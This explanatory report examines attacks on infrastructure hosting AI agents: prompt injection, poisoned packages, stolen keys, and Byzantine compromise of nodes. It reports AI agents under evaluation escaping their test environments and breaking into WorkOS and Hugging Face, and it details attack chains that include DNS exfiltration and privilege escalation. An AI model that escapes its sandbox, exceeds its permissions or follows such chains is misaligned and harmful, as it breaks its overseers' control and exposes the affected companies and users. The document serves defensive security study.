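# Compromise of infrastructure hosting AI agents: how attackers take over some of the machines, and what limits the damage

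## How AI agents are hosted, and what it means for some of the machines to be compromised

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to pursue a goal by taking actions. It runs code, edits files, queries databases and sends messages, often over many steps and without a person watching each one. Besides the model, an agent includes external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. All of these run on ordinary computers, which identify one another by secret keys and tokens. An outsider who breaks into one of these computers or steals a key gains some power over the agents. How much depends on which machine it was and what the other machines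 will accept from it.

A *node* is a machine, virtual machine or container host that runs part of such a system. The *compromised subset* is the set of nodes that an attacker controls while the others still run as intended.

### One request through the machines

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes an agent that looks after a payment service on Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across a cluster of machines. After an alert about rising checkout errors, the agent has to find the cause and propose a repair. Other published designs cover the steps before and around these.

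An *orchestrator* starts the agent. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes an orchestrator that looks the agent up in a registry, then fetches, validates and launches its software image. The orchestrator belongs to the *control plane*, the services that start workloads, set permissions and hand out credentials for all other nodes. The control plane gives the new agent a *workload identity*, a short-lived credential that is specific to that one running program and replaces a stored password. Podala Narasimha also ties each credential to one receiving service, so it doesn't work at any other.

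The request to start an agent and the commands that give it work can take different routes. In *Orchard* (2026), an open-source framework for building agents, requests to create or delete a sandbox go through the central orchestrator, while commands for a running sandbox go straight to that sandbox. A machine that runs sandboxes therefore doesn't need permission to create them on other machines.

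The agent now runs on a *worker*, a node that runs agents or processes their data. *Tide* (2026) describes hosted platforms where one host serves many customers' agents and each agent has its own microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. The microVM runs the *harness*, the program that assembles the model's input, calls the model and carries out the actions the model requests.

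To work out what the alert means, the harness has to reach the model. The model runs on a *model server*, which in many deployments belongs to an outside company that wants a key with every request. A *gateway* can stand in between. The harness presents its workload identity, and the gateway checks it and forwards the request with the company's key, which the worker never sees. (Podala Narasimha also allows agents to reach the model directly, under a cloud identity that permits nothing else.)

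Suppose the model asks for recent logs. That request also goes through the gateway, which checks that this agent may read them, and a tool server fetches the logs with its own credentials. The model then proposes a restart. The gateway's rules class a restart in production as disruptive, so the gateway holds the call until an engineer approves it. The approval covers only that exact call and expires. The gateway then exchanges the token it received for a narrower one that can name both the requester and the agent, so that the tool server can refuse anything either of them isn't allowed to do. Finally, the cluster's API server, which handles every change to the cluster, checks the restart against its own rules and carries it out.

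If the model had written a diagnostic script instead, the harness would have sent it to a *sandbox*, an isolated environment for unreviewed code. Podala Narasimha's sandboxes hold no token and have no access to the internet. *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic's account of its own hosted service, describes a first version without that separation. It kept the harness, the session log and the sandbox in one container, so the model's code ran beside the credentials. To get the tokens, an attacker only had to use malicious text to persuade the model to read its own environment, and could then have started fresh, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic moved the harness out of the container and put the tokens for custom tools in a vault. When the model calls such a tool, a proxy receives a token tied to the session, fetches the matching credential from the vault and makes the call, so neither the sandbox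 nor the harness ever holds the credential.

Agents also contact other agents. A *registry* records which agents exist, who owns them and which of them may talk to each other. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) studies SAGA, a design in which the registry (SAGA's term is "Provider") also enforces the rules. An agent that wants to reach another first asks the registry, which checks the contact policy that the other agent's owner has set. If the policy allows it, the registry returns the contact details and a one-time key. The two agents use that key to derive an access token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. Once the token runs out, the calling agent has to go back to the registry.

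### A deployment of 600 agents

A company might run 600 agents on 12 workers, with 50 agents on each worker and 4 workers in each of 3 clusters. One gateway holds the model provider's keys for all the agents. The registry runs as 4 replicas, copies that should all give the same answer. Another service signs the tokens that identify the agents to the rest of the system. If each part runs on its own machine, the system has 18 nodes, not counting the servers that run each cluster's orchestrator or the model servers, which belong to the provider.

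Fifty agents per worker is a modest figure. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the sandbox system of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, where one production node peaked at 1,048 containers and 524 microVMs in a single day. The sandboxes are used to train agents, and so many fit on one machine because about 90% of them use no more than 5% of the processor capacity they request.

| Part | Nodes | Agents that depend on one such node | What an intruder finds there |
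|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 12 | 50 | Its agents' data and workload identities |
| Gateway | 1 | 600 | The model provider's keys, and all traffic to the models |
| Registry replica | 4 | Up to 600, if the other parts believe its answers | Contact policies, one-time keys, owners' personal data |
| Token-signing service | 1 | 600 | The key that makes new valid tokens |

One worker and the gateway each make up about 6% of the machines, but an intruder on the worker reaches 50 agents directly, while an intruder on the gateway can read the model traffic of all 600. An intruder who takes all four workers in a cluster holds 22% of the machines and a third of the agents. The number of captured machines is therefore a poor measure of damage unless the machines do the same job.

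### The attacker

An outsider who controls *f* of the *n* nodes can read everything on them, including memory and stored keys, and can change everything, including the software. The other *n* − *f* nodes still run as intended, although they may receive false messages from the captured ones. Because nodes differ so much in reach, it is often more useful to count captured nodes within one group. Laws and colleagues do this for SAGA, assuming that the attacker controls at most *f* of the 2*f* + 1 replicas that enforce the rules and at most *g* of the 2*g* + 1 replicas that store the data. The captured replicas may include the leader of either group.

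*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) assumes an even stronger adversary, one that can coordinate all the captured nodes and delay messages between honest ones, though not forever. It cannot break cryptography, so it cannot forge the signature of a node outside its control, recover a message from its digest (a short fingerprint of the message), or find two messages with the same digest. Many later protocols for services with some hostile replicas build on this work.

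This last limit offers only partial protection, because a valid signature shows that somebody used the right key, and on a captured node the attacker has that key. An attacker who captures the token-signing service in the example can issue a valid token in the name of any of the 600 agents without breaking the cryptography.

For decades, engineers have planned mostly for machines that fail by stopping. In a *crash fault*, a node stops responding, its peers notice, and a replica takes over. SAGA's designers suggested handling such faults with Raft, a standard protocol that keeps replicas' records identical through crashes. In a *Byzantine fault*, a node may do anything, including give different answers to different peers. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in which generals around an enemy city must agree on a plan by messenger while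 some of them are traitors. If the commander tells a lieutenant to attack, but another lieutenant reports that the commander said to retreat, the first lieutenant knows that one of them is lying but can't tell which from the messages.

Suppose an owner discovers that an agent has gone rogue and orders the registry to revoke it. If the registry has crashed, the owner gets no reply and knows to try again, but an attacker who controls the registry can discard the order and return a forged acknowledgement, leaving the owner to believe that the agent is off. The attacker can also have a compromised node behave correctly for weeks and misbehave once, so a good record is weak evidence that a node is not compromised.

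Security engineers commonly sort harm, including harm from a captured node, under three headings: *confidentiality* (who can read data), *integrity* (whether data and decisions are correct), and *availability* (whether the service works for those entitled to it). Laws and colleagues used these headings to sort the attacks that a captured SAGA registry can carry out. It can violate confidentiality by copying owners' email addresses and login credentials. It can violate integrity by admitting a user without checking for a real person behind the account, or by giving one-time keys to agents that have no permission to make contact. It can reduce availability by turning away valid registrations or blocking agents from partners they are allowed to contact.

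The distinction matters because repair and defence work differently for each. Replacing the captured machine with a clean one usually restores a blocked connection, although a corrupted registration can keep occupying the one place a user is allowed. A thief still has any stolen login details after the replacement, and can use them to get into other accounts if the owner reused the password. Honest replicas can outvote a false answer but can't prevent a leak. Each replica keeps its own copy of the data, so adding replicas of the registry would, if anything, give a thief more places to steal from. Both Castro and Liskov and Laws and colleagues exclude leaks from their guarantees.

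### A deceived agent and a captured host

Much of the writing on agent security is about a different attack, *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may follow it because language models have no firm boundary between instructions and data. David C therefore calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can steer it into using privileges the outsider lacks. The attacker deceives the model without touching the machine, which still runs as its owner configured it.

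Research on prompt injection usually assumes that the computer running the agent has not been compromised. In *Flowsh* (2026), which proposes a safer command shell for agents, the adversary can plant text in web pages and emails but cannot directly observe or tamper with what passes between the agent and the model. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) assumes that the operating-system kernel can be trusted and excludes direct access to the host from its scope. Podala Narasimha assumes that the attacker fully controls the agent's choices, but that the kernel, the gateway and the control plane can be trusted. These assumptions are reasonable for the problems those works address, but few others seem to have studied what happens when the machine itself is compromised. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies and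 looked closely at 22 that ran attacks and released materials. The evidence focused on prompts, memory and tools, mostly with a single agent, and gave less coverage to attacks on the wider system. Baek and colleagues caution that this describes the studies they selected and not the whole field.

An intruder who controls a worker can rewrite the prompt before it leaves the machine, alter the model's reply before the harness acts on it, or bypass the model and use the agent's token directly. Even a well-trained model running untouched on the provider's server can't prevent this, because it can't refuse requests it never receives. The Australian Signals Directorate says that someone who uses stolen keys or tokens to act as a trusted agent bypasses the agent's behavioural guardrails, and that monitoring tuned to normal behaviour may miss it.

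Checks made by other machines still work after an attacker takes over a worker. Podala Narasimha describes an attack in which a planted log line contains an instruction for the planner agent to shrink the checkout service to zero copies. Three barriers stand in the way: a separate reader agent that passes on log contents only as quoted data, a rule at the gateway, and a second rule at the API server. If the attacker controls the worker that runs both agents, the separation between reader and planner is lost. The sandbox and the monitor that kills any program trying to access a forbidden token also fail, because both depend on the worker's kernel. The gateway and the API server still block the command. If the attacker takes over the gateway as well, only the API server's rule remains.

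One of these attacks can lead to the other. A deceived agent may run code that escapes its sandbox through a flaw in the isolation software, which gives the attacker control of the host. Podala Narasimha's design reduces this risk but does not remove it.

### Four answers, two assumptions

Defenders can divide the system and limit what each credential gives access to, so that an intruder can reach little else with what they find on one worker. They can give keys only to machines that prove what software they have loaded, using a signed statement rooted in their hardware. They can replicate decisions and split keys among several nodes, so that no compromised node can decide or sign alone. Or they can accept that some machines will be compromised and concentrate on detecting the intrusion, revoking the credentials and rebuilding from clean copies.

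These answers differ on two assumptions that Castro and Liskov stated for replicated services in 1999. The first is that nodes fail independently, so that only some of them are compromised. To support this, Castro and Liskov advised giving each node different software, a different root password and a different administrator. The second is that honest copies given the same request in the same state produce the same result. This holds for a registry looking up a rule but, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), not for agents whose output varies from run to run.

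## How outsiders get in and steal keys

The attacks that companies and security firms reported in 2026 followed four main routes. Some attackers found a management interface open to anyone on the internet, and some exploited a flaw in a gateway or workflow tool. Others put hostile code into a software package that machines then installed. The rest used a valid key stolen elsewhere. One route often leads to another, because almost any machine an attacker breaks into holds keys to other machines.

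### Interfaces open to the internet

Owners usually manage software for building and running agents through a web page or programming interface. The cloud security company Wiz reports in *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* that most of these tools ship without a login, so anyone who finds the address can use them. For 90 days, Wiz ran *honeypots* (decoy servers that attract and record attacks) imitating LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, and several other popular AI tools.

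Some attackers got into the decoy gateways using the kind of default master key that careless owners leave unchanged. They then asked the model behind the gateway for its name and used the answer to decide whether to steal the key, use the model on the spot or move on. Others exploited a bug in the gateway's login check. When a token failed the check, the software let the request through without restrictions, so attackers could use a made-up token. Some intruders also read the master key from the running program's memory, because it wasn't stored in any file on disk. Whoever wrote their tools knew LiteLLM's internals well.

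Wiz also recorded attackers using prompt injection to get into the host. They sent exposed agents text that apparently told them to run a command contacting the attacker's server. If the server was contacted, the attacker knew that the agent followed instructions from strangers and could run programs. Where this worked, the attackers then installed cryptocurrency-mining software. Wiz did not capture the prompts and inferred their content from what the decoys did next.

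Wiz published no total, so its study is better evidence of what attackers do than of how often they do it. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on a worldwide network of decoys, including attacks on a critical LiteLLM flaw within five days of its disclosure. Cohen and Fogel (2026), of Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days around the start of 2026, or about 875 a day. Because one study counted attempts and the other sessions, and they used different decoys, these figures can't show whether attacks became more frequent.

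WorkOS, which sells login and identity services to other software companies, had an internal tool that let its sales staff look up customers. Anyone on the internet could reach it, and it accepted a guessable credential meant for developers' own machines. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident*, the intruder first got in on 25 October. Nobody noticed until 30 October, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of a connected system. By then the intruder had finished copying records in bulk, but took only sales and support data, such as contact details and summaries of calls.

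*AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026), published on 4 November, grouped the WorkOS case with two attacks on hosting platforms. Two days later WorkOS announced that the intruder was an AI agent, which had escaped from its test environment while a security researcher was running it through a hacking benchmark. (OpenAI (2026) had disclosed in July that models under evaluation had acted inside the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.) The researcher came forward and said that the data had been deleted. The WorkOS case is therefore good evidence of how easily an automated search finds an open interface, but not of what criminals want.

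### Flaws in gateways and workflow tools

In August 2026 Microsoft described break-ins at three kinds of AI service.

One victim ran LiteLLM as its gateway. The server held the API keys for its model providers, a master key, its database login details, and records of *virtual keys*, which the gateway issues to applications so that they never handle the providers' keys. Microsoft thinks the attacker probably combined two flaws. One let a logged-in user run commands on the server through a feature for testing tool connections, and the other could let an outsider bypass the login.

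The attacker first copied everything in the gateway's settings that looked like a password or key, including the database login, and used that login to copy the tables of model settings and virtual keys. The attacker also prepared the server to mine cryptocurrency, removed rival miners' scheduled jobs, and added a login key to get back in later.

Another victim ran RAGFlow, which lets a model answer questions from an organisation's own documents. RAGFlow stores the model settings of each team or customer that uses it, including their provider keys. The attacker seems to have tested the server several days before breaking in, by getting it to fetch a web address. Microsoft isn't sure which flaw the attacker then used to break in. Once inside, the attacker altered the application to send them a copy of each new provider key that anyone entered. The added code loaded each time the service started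 and suppressed its own errors, so users wouldn't notice if a copy failed to send. Microsoft found no mining on this server. If an owner suspected a theft and entered a new key on the same machine, the attacker would have received that key too.

The remaining case involved Kestra, a tool that runs sequences of automated tasks called workflows. A flaw let the attacker skip the login and define a new workflow, which a worker then ran. Because Kestra is designed to run tasks, the attacker needed no further flaw to execute code. The worker could also connect to the software that manages containers on its host. The attacker used that connection to read the settings of neighbouring containers, which often hold cloud keys and database passwords. The attacker installed a miner here too. Later, the attacker collected more data and put it in Kestra's own storage, which left fewer files for an investigator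 to find.

A gateway holds keys for many applications, while a web server typically holds only the few that its own application needs. One LiteLLM server can have keys for every model provider it serves. Wiz points out that it may also have permissions in the company's cloud account and connections to internal tools. In Microsoft's case the break-in also exposed the virtual keys, so the damage extended to applications that had never held a provider key. After such a theft, the owner has to replace the provider keys, the master key, the database password and every virtual key as well as the machine, because one forgotten key may let the thief back in.

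### Poisoned packages

Attackers can get into a server with no open interface through the code it downloads from outside. *Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026) reconstructs an attack on a Kubernetes cluster in Microsoft's cloud. A poisoned package arrived in a container running an AI model, and within 86 seconds the attacker had taken the container's identity credentials out of the cluster. The attacker exploited no known software flaw and did not have to escape from the container.

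Neither the package installation nor the credential request looked suspicious. AI containers install packages thousands of times a day across production clusters, and security teams have learned to ignore it. The hostile code then requested credentials from the cloud's identity service in the same form legitimate programs use. Sharma and Sedai list three kinds of credential that an attacker can find in a single container like this: tokens for other services in the cluster, credentials for the systems that build and store software, and access to the cloud account.

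Model files carry a similar risk, because some formats can contain code that runs when a program loads the file. Almost every production system that Sharma and Sedai analysed loaded such files without scanning them. Their figure of 86 seconds comes from one reconstructed attack and may not be typical, but 86 seconds is probably too little time for a person to read an alert and step in.

Attackers have also planted malicious code in gateway software. Wiz's *The ROI of Agentic Remediation* mentions a malicious release of LiteLLM, version 1.107.0, uploaded on 21 October 2026 to PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, and to Docker, which distributes ready-made containers. A company that installed it would have run the attacker's code beside its provider keys, even if it had carefully closed its interfaces. One upload can also reach many companies, since they all download the same release.

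### Keys that make a break-in unnecessary

In mid-October an intruder used leaked internal credentials to enter Zeabur, a platform where developers host applications. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the intruder read about 3.2 million environment variables from 321,810 accounts. Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and most applications keep their passwords and API keys there. Zeabur's administrator tokens had no expiry date, and nobody had changed them since January 2024. The company had replaced credentials after an earlier breach in August but had missed these tokens.

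From 9 September to 7 October, somebody used stolen credentials to copy internal data from TiDB Cloud, a hosted database service. A supplier's credentials can also give attackers access to its customers' systems. Customers of Qubole, a data-processing service, had configured their cloud accounts to allow access from Qubole's. Morrow, Johnstone and Read (2026) found in *Trusted by Default* that between 14 and 26 October an intruder used credentials from an account associated with Qubole to enter several of these customers' accounts, where they collected secrets, read stored files and tested any other credentials they found.

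An attacker stole a key from Railway, another hosting platform, and did more damage with it than in the break-in itself. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), Railway ran several customers' builds, the jobs that turn source code into a running application, together on one virtual machine. At 07:28 UTC on 20 October, the attacker used an unknown flaw to get partly out of one build and read some of the host's files. These included the credential that build servers use to identify themselves to Railway's internal systems.

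Railway had intended this credential only for build work, such as storing finished applications. But the system that scheduled builds also accepted it, which let the attacker read records containing secrets from other builds. The credential also gave access to stored snapshots of source code, including Railway's own, which the attacker used to look for more flaws.

An alert about odd requests reached an engineer at 13:58, six and a half hours after the break-in. Railway replaced the stolen credential at 17:28 and believed it had closed the attacker's way in. It did not know that the attacker had its source code, and the attacker found a second way in. Railway removed the intruder at 09:24 the next morning, 26 hours after the first exploit. By then the attacker had obtained and decrypted secrets from as many as 100,000 workspaces, or 1.85% of the total. The stolen credential was meant to give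 only narrow access, but the services that received it did not enforce the limits.

### Scale and speed

In November 2026 one attacker automated nearly the whole process, getting in through React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software that owners could have patched many months earlier. CloudSEK's *React2Keys*, named after the campaign, reports more than 50,000 credentials stolen from over 19,000 victims, and links the compromised systems to more than 400 organisations. *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) says the campaign lasted 10 days, and ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026) dates the main run to 9–19 November.

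IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026) describes an attacker whose software watched public logs of new website certificates, so it could probe a site within minutes of its launch. The software copied every secret it could find on a vulnerable server, estimated what each was worth and tested the most valuable ones first. It tried stolen AI keys with about ten model providers. The attacker ran models on victims' subscriptions and used stolen cloud accounts to scan for more victims. In one case, the attacker emptied a company's password vault with a single credential. The attacker also left behind a login key that still works after a server's owner patches the flaw.

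The total of 50,000 covers keys of every kind, taken from web servers in general, so it doesn't show how many AI keys were stolen. But attackers have targeted AI keys from early on. Microsoft's *Defending against the CVE-2025-55182 React2Shell vulnerability in React Server Components* reported in December 2025 that attackers using the same flaw were looking for OpenAI keys and Kubernetes credentials.

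Two other investigations give some idea of the growth since then. Talos' *UAT-10608* describes an earlier campaign through React2Shell that compromised 766 servers. Of these, 91.5% held database credentials, 78.2% held private keys for logging in to other machines, and 25.6% held credentials for Amazon's cloud. The DFIR Report, which analyses intrusions, found logs on another operation's server that recorded more than 900 successful break-ins through the flaw. React2Keys had about 25 times as many victims as the campaign that Talos studied. The comparison is rough because investigators had only the data that each attacker left accessible, but it suggests that a flaw can become more dangerous over time if attackers improve their tools faster than owners install patches.

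In October the attacks also reached companies that host other people's AI applications. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, counted at least nine such platforms that disclosed incidents that month. By 3 November they had added three more, including Trigger.dev, a service for running background jobs, which had published no technical details. The reported share of affected users was often small, such as 1.4% for OpenCode, which makes a coding agent (The Hacker News, *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys*, 2026). A small percentage can still mean many victims, as with Railway's 100,000 workspaces.

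Northflank, another hosting platform, received a warning from Wiz at 11:43 UTC on 30 October, and its engineers looked at it one minute later (Northflank, 2026). At 13:58 the company told customers to assume that all their environment variables had been decrypted. By 15:12 several customers had confirmed that somebody was using their AI keys. According to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026), the company had not yet disclosed how the attackers got in or how many customers they had affected.

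Part of the speed comes from attackers' own AI agents. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) described one such operation in September. Cooper and colleagues believe that Railway's attacker used models with their safeguards removed, and they called the defence "a contest of agent speed". *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reported very rapid growth in successful attacks of this kind during November. *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident* (Tricot, 2026) attributes a theft of customers' credentials from Airbyte, a service that moves data between applications, to the same wave. Wiz sells protection against these attacks, and a breached company has reason to present its attacker as formidable, but the timelines from Railway and Northflank support the claim that these attacks are fast.

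### What each kind of key is worth to a thief

Most of the credentials in these cases are *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who presents them. They differ in what they give access to and how long they last. The table lists them roughly from least to most dangerous.

| Credential | What a thief can do with it | How long it works |
|---|---|---|
| Workload identity | Act as one running program | Usually minutes or hours, but a thief who stays on the machine can collect new ones |
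| Provider API key | Use AI models at the owner's expense | Typically until somebody revokes it |
| Bearer token for internal services | Anything that the services accepting it allow | Until it expires, which may be never |
| Signing key | Issue valid tokens in any name | Until every service stops trusting the key |
| Attestation key | Pass off a hostile machine as one that runs approved software | Until the services that check machines reject the key |

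The order is not strict. A thief can do more harm in an hour with a workload identity that has broad permissions than in a month with a provider key that has a low spending limit. An automated thief can use a short-lived credential immediately, so expiry limits the damage but does not prevent it. Sharma and Sedai found that 51% of the workload identities they observed in production were completely inactive. An owner who has forgotten an identity is unlikely to notice when someone else starts using it.

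A theft from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how long a provider key can stay useful. In March 2026 one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server, with a web application in front that was supposed to require a Google login. An AI system had written the application, and a flaw in it silently switched the login off. The server stayed open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and simply asked an agent for its provider key, which the agent gave. (Anthropic had removed this weakness from its own hosted service by keeping credentials out of the agent's reach.)

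The thief used the key for three weeks, until METR traced the traffic to the server and replaced the credentials there. By then the thief had consumed credits worth about $600,000. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that would have revealed the theft. METR (2026) also explains that its staff were used to heavy traffic and frequent errors, and that at the time nobody could set a spending limit on this type of key. The key gave access only to public models, and METR found no sign that the thief had reached anything else.

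A bill may arrive too late to prevent large losses from a stolen key. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) describes a small company in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month on AI. A thief with its Google key ran up more than $82,000 in roughly two days. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports about $740,000 in unauthorised use of stolen keys after the Railway breach.

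A stolen token for internal services may let a thief control the owner's agents, whereas a provider key by itself gives access only to models. Zeabur's administrator tokens and Railway's build credential were both for internal services, and each gave access to the secrets of many thousands of accounts.

The thieves in these cases took credentials that somebody else had issued. The ranking therefore puts signing and attestation keys in the top two places based on how they work, not on recorded thefts of them from AI platforms. Cancelling tokens forged with a stolen signing key doesn't stop the thief, who can forge more. The owner has to replace the key and make every service reject the old one.

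A machine uses an *attestation key* to sign statements that prove what software it has loaded. A thief with this key can get a hostile machine approved and collect any secrets the system releases to approved machines, which might include a signing key. An attestation key may also be harder to replace than a password because its authority comes from the hardware.

### What the attackers wanted

Most of the attackers whose aims are known wanted credentials or computing power. They installed cryptocurrency-mining software on the systems of two of the three victims Microsoft described. Thieves also use stolen AI keys to run language models on somebody else's account, a practice called *LLMjacking*, and Cohen and Fogel documented a criminal marketplace that sells such access. Zenity found attackers using hijacked AI services to run their own hacking agents against other targets, so a victim may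 pay for attacks on third parties.

Some buyers may want the models' answers as training material. On the day of the Railway breach, Cooper (2026), in *Security Disclosure*, connected it to a series of attacks on hosting platforms that targeted AI providers. Railway later investigated and concluded from the evidence that the attacker planned to sell the keys to resellers, whose customers would use them for *distillation*, which means training one model on another's output. The attacker did not admit to this plan.

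McCarthy and Ramati mention another attacker, aligned with the Chinese state, that tried to use AI agents to compromise software suppliers, from which it could have reached their customers. Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, reports that a breach at Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, gave attackers chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of the workspaces on Notion, an online tool for notes and documents. Most of the transcripts could not be traced to a particular customer.

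These reports contain almost nothing about attackers quietly changing what an agent did. That is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because the known intrusions came to light through signs that a careful saboteur would not leave. METR saw a surge in model use, WorkOS saw heavy queries, and Northflank's customers saw activity on their AI accounts. An intruder who altered one instruction and left would cause none of these. If the agent then gave a bad answer, its owner might well mistake it for an ordinary model error.

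The RAGFlow attacker had already changed the application's code and taken care to hide any errors. Microsoft reports that the attacker used this access to copy keys, but the same access would probably have let them change which model the application used or what it sent to the model. Honeypots are no better at revealing sabotage, because a decoy has no customers and no real work for an intruder to corrupt.

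## One worker to several clusters: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where people publish AI models, datasets and small applications called Spaces. In July 2026 an intruder broke into one of the workers that process uploaded datasets, then gained full administrative rights over several of the company's clusters. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that the intruder was a group of its own models that had left a test environment. About 700 agents took part, according to *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent investigation by Swarm traces based on public evidence. Hugging Face did not know any of this at first, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the intruder only as an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model.

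The workers in this case processed datasets, but a platform that runs agents on Kubernetes also has workers that handle material from strangers, a store of keys, and clusters that may accept some of the same credentials.

The case is unusually well documented because Hugging Face obtained some of the intruder's own logs. The intruder worked from a sandbox at another hosting company, which Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, identifies as Modal. The intruder had gained full control of this sandbox, which belonged to a public code-testing service run by one of the company's customers. While shutting the intruder out, Hugging Face retrieved logs from the sandbox and matched them with its own records. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the resulting summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July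 and 14:14 on 13 July, an average of two to three a minute. The true number is probably higher, since Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered.

The summary comes from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline dated 27 July. Security companies and bloggers have since written many analyses of the attack, but most retell this timeline, so agreement among them is usually not independent confirmation.

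### From a dataset to the node

When someone uploads a dataset, a worker at Hugging Face reads the files along with settings that describe how to load them. The intruder uploaded datasets with malicious settings that exploited two flaws in the loading program. One flaw let the intruder read the worker's local files and obtain its source code and environment variables, including secrets and tokens. The other let the intruder run code on the worker by hiding it in a template.

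The intruder's sandbox had no direct network path to Hugging Face's cluster, so the intruder had the worker upload results through Hugging Face's public interface to datasets that the intruder controlled, then read them from outside. Swarm traces adds that the agents also smuggled data out in DNS requests, the lookups that turn website names into addresses. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that when one channel failed, the intruder switched to another. Blocking unfamiliar destinations would have been only a partial defence, because some of the traffic went to Hugging Face itself.

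The intruder now controlled one container, running on a node that had a separate identity with more rights. The container could reach the cloud provider's *metadata service*, which gives each machine its own cloud credentials. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) explains that the intruder collected the node's credentials there and converted them into a bearer token for the cluster. The cluster then treated the intruder as one of its own nodes and issued tokens for other components on request.

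Those tokens gave the intruder further permissions. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) lists tokens belonging to the storage software, followed by a role that could start containers anywhere in the cluster. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, adds that the cluster had no admission rule against privileged workloads. An *admission rule* is a check that a cluster applies to each new workload before starting it. A privileged container has nearly the same power over a machine as the machine's administrator. The role and the missing rule together probably explain how the intruder got root access (complete control) on a node.

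Accounts of the attack differ on how much of it depended on software flaws. *Deviant Machines* (2026) describes agents chaining previously unknown vulnerabilities to get from one worker to administrative access. trackr.live argues that after the intruder first ran code on the worker, nearly every step used a valid credential or a permission that Hugging Face had already granted. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) goes further, claiming that no step in the escalation required defeating an authentication control. Delinea sells credential-management products, so this reading suits its business, but the recorded steps mostly support it. The intruder got in through flaws in the loading program and used credentials for the rest of the escalation. Fixing those flaws would have blocked this way in, but an intruder who found another could have followed the same route.

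### What the 136 keys opened

With control of a node, the intruder could read the cluster's stored secrets. One stored object held 136 keys, two of which were especially useful.

One was for Tailscale, a service that joins a company's machines into a private network wherever they are. Hugging Face used the key to add machines for *continuous integration* (CI), the automatic building and testing of code. The key was reusable and worked on any machine. The intruder copied it to a series of outside sandboxes and, as Tailscale (2026) reports, enrolled 181 of them in Hugging Face's network over several days. Each received the same access as a real CI machine.

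The intruder captured some of Hugging Face's machines and also added its own. This complicates the usual picture of an attacker who controls *f* of *n* nodes, because both numbers grew. A defender who relies on most of the machines being honest also has to control who can add one.

Tailscale, which makes the network product, found no flaw in its software but wrote that it should have been able to prevent the misuse anyway. It already offered a replacement for such keys, based on workload identity. A CI job asks the cloud platform for a short-lived signed token, which Tailscale checks before letting the machine join. This leaves no stored key to steal, and if the owner configures the system carefully, the token doesn't work outside CI. Tailscale admits that too few customers use the feature and that it should have made the safer choice more obvious.

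The intruder also configured the Tailscale software on its machines not to send logs to the company. The machines at the other end of the connections can still keep their own records of traffic, but customers have to switch those records on and write rules that raise an alert when there is a mismatch.

The other useful key belonged to an internal *connector*, a service that Hugging Face used in several clusters, all of which accepted the same credential. At 22:43 UTC on 11 July, the intruder used the credential to become an administrator of more than one cluster. According to trackr.live, it gained control of two of them within one second. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* attributes this access to a provisioning error that had placed the connector's account in the Kubernetes group with unrestricted rights.

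Each cluster has its own API server, so a division into clusters would normally contain a break-in. Here the clusters shared a valid credential for an account with full rights, so each server accepted the intruder's requests. In the example of 600 agents, a shared credential like this would extend an intruder's reach from the 50 agents on one worker to all 600.

The secrets also included a private key for signing identity tokens. The tokens were short-lived, but this offered little protection because the intruder could make another whenever one expired.

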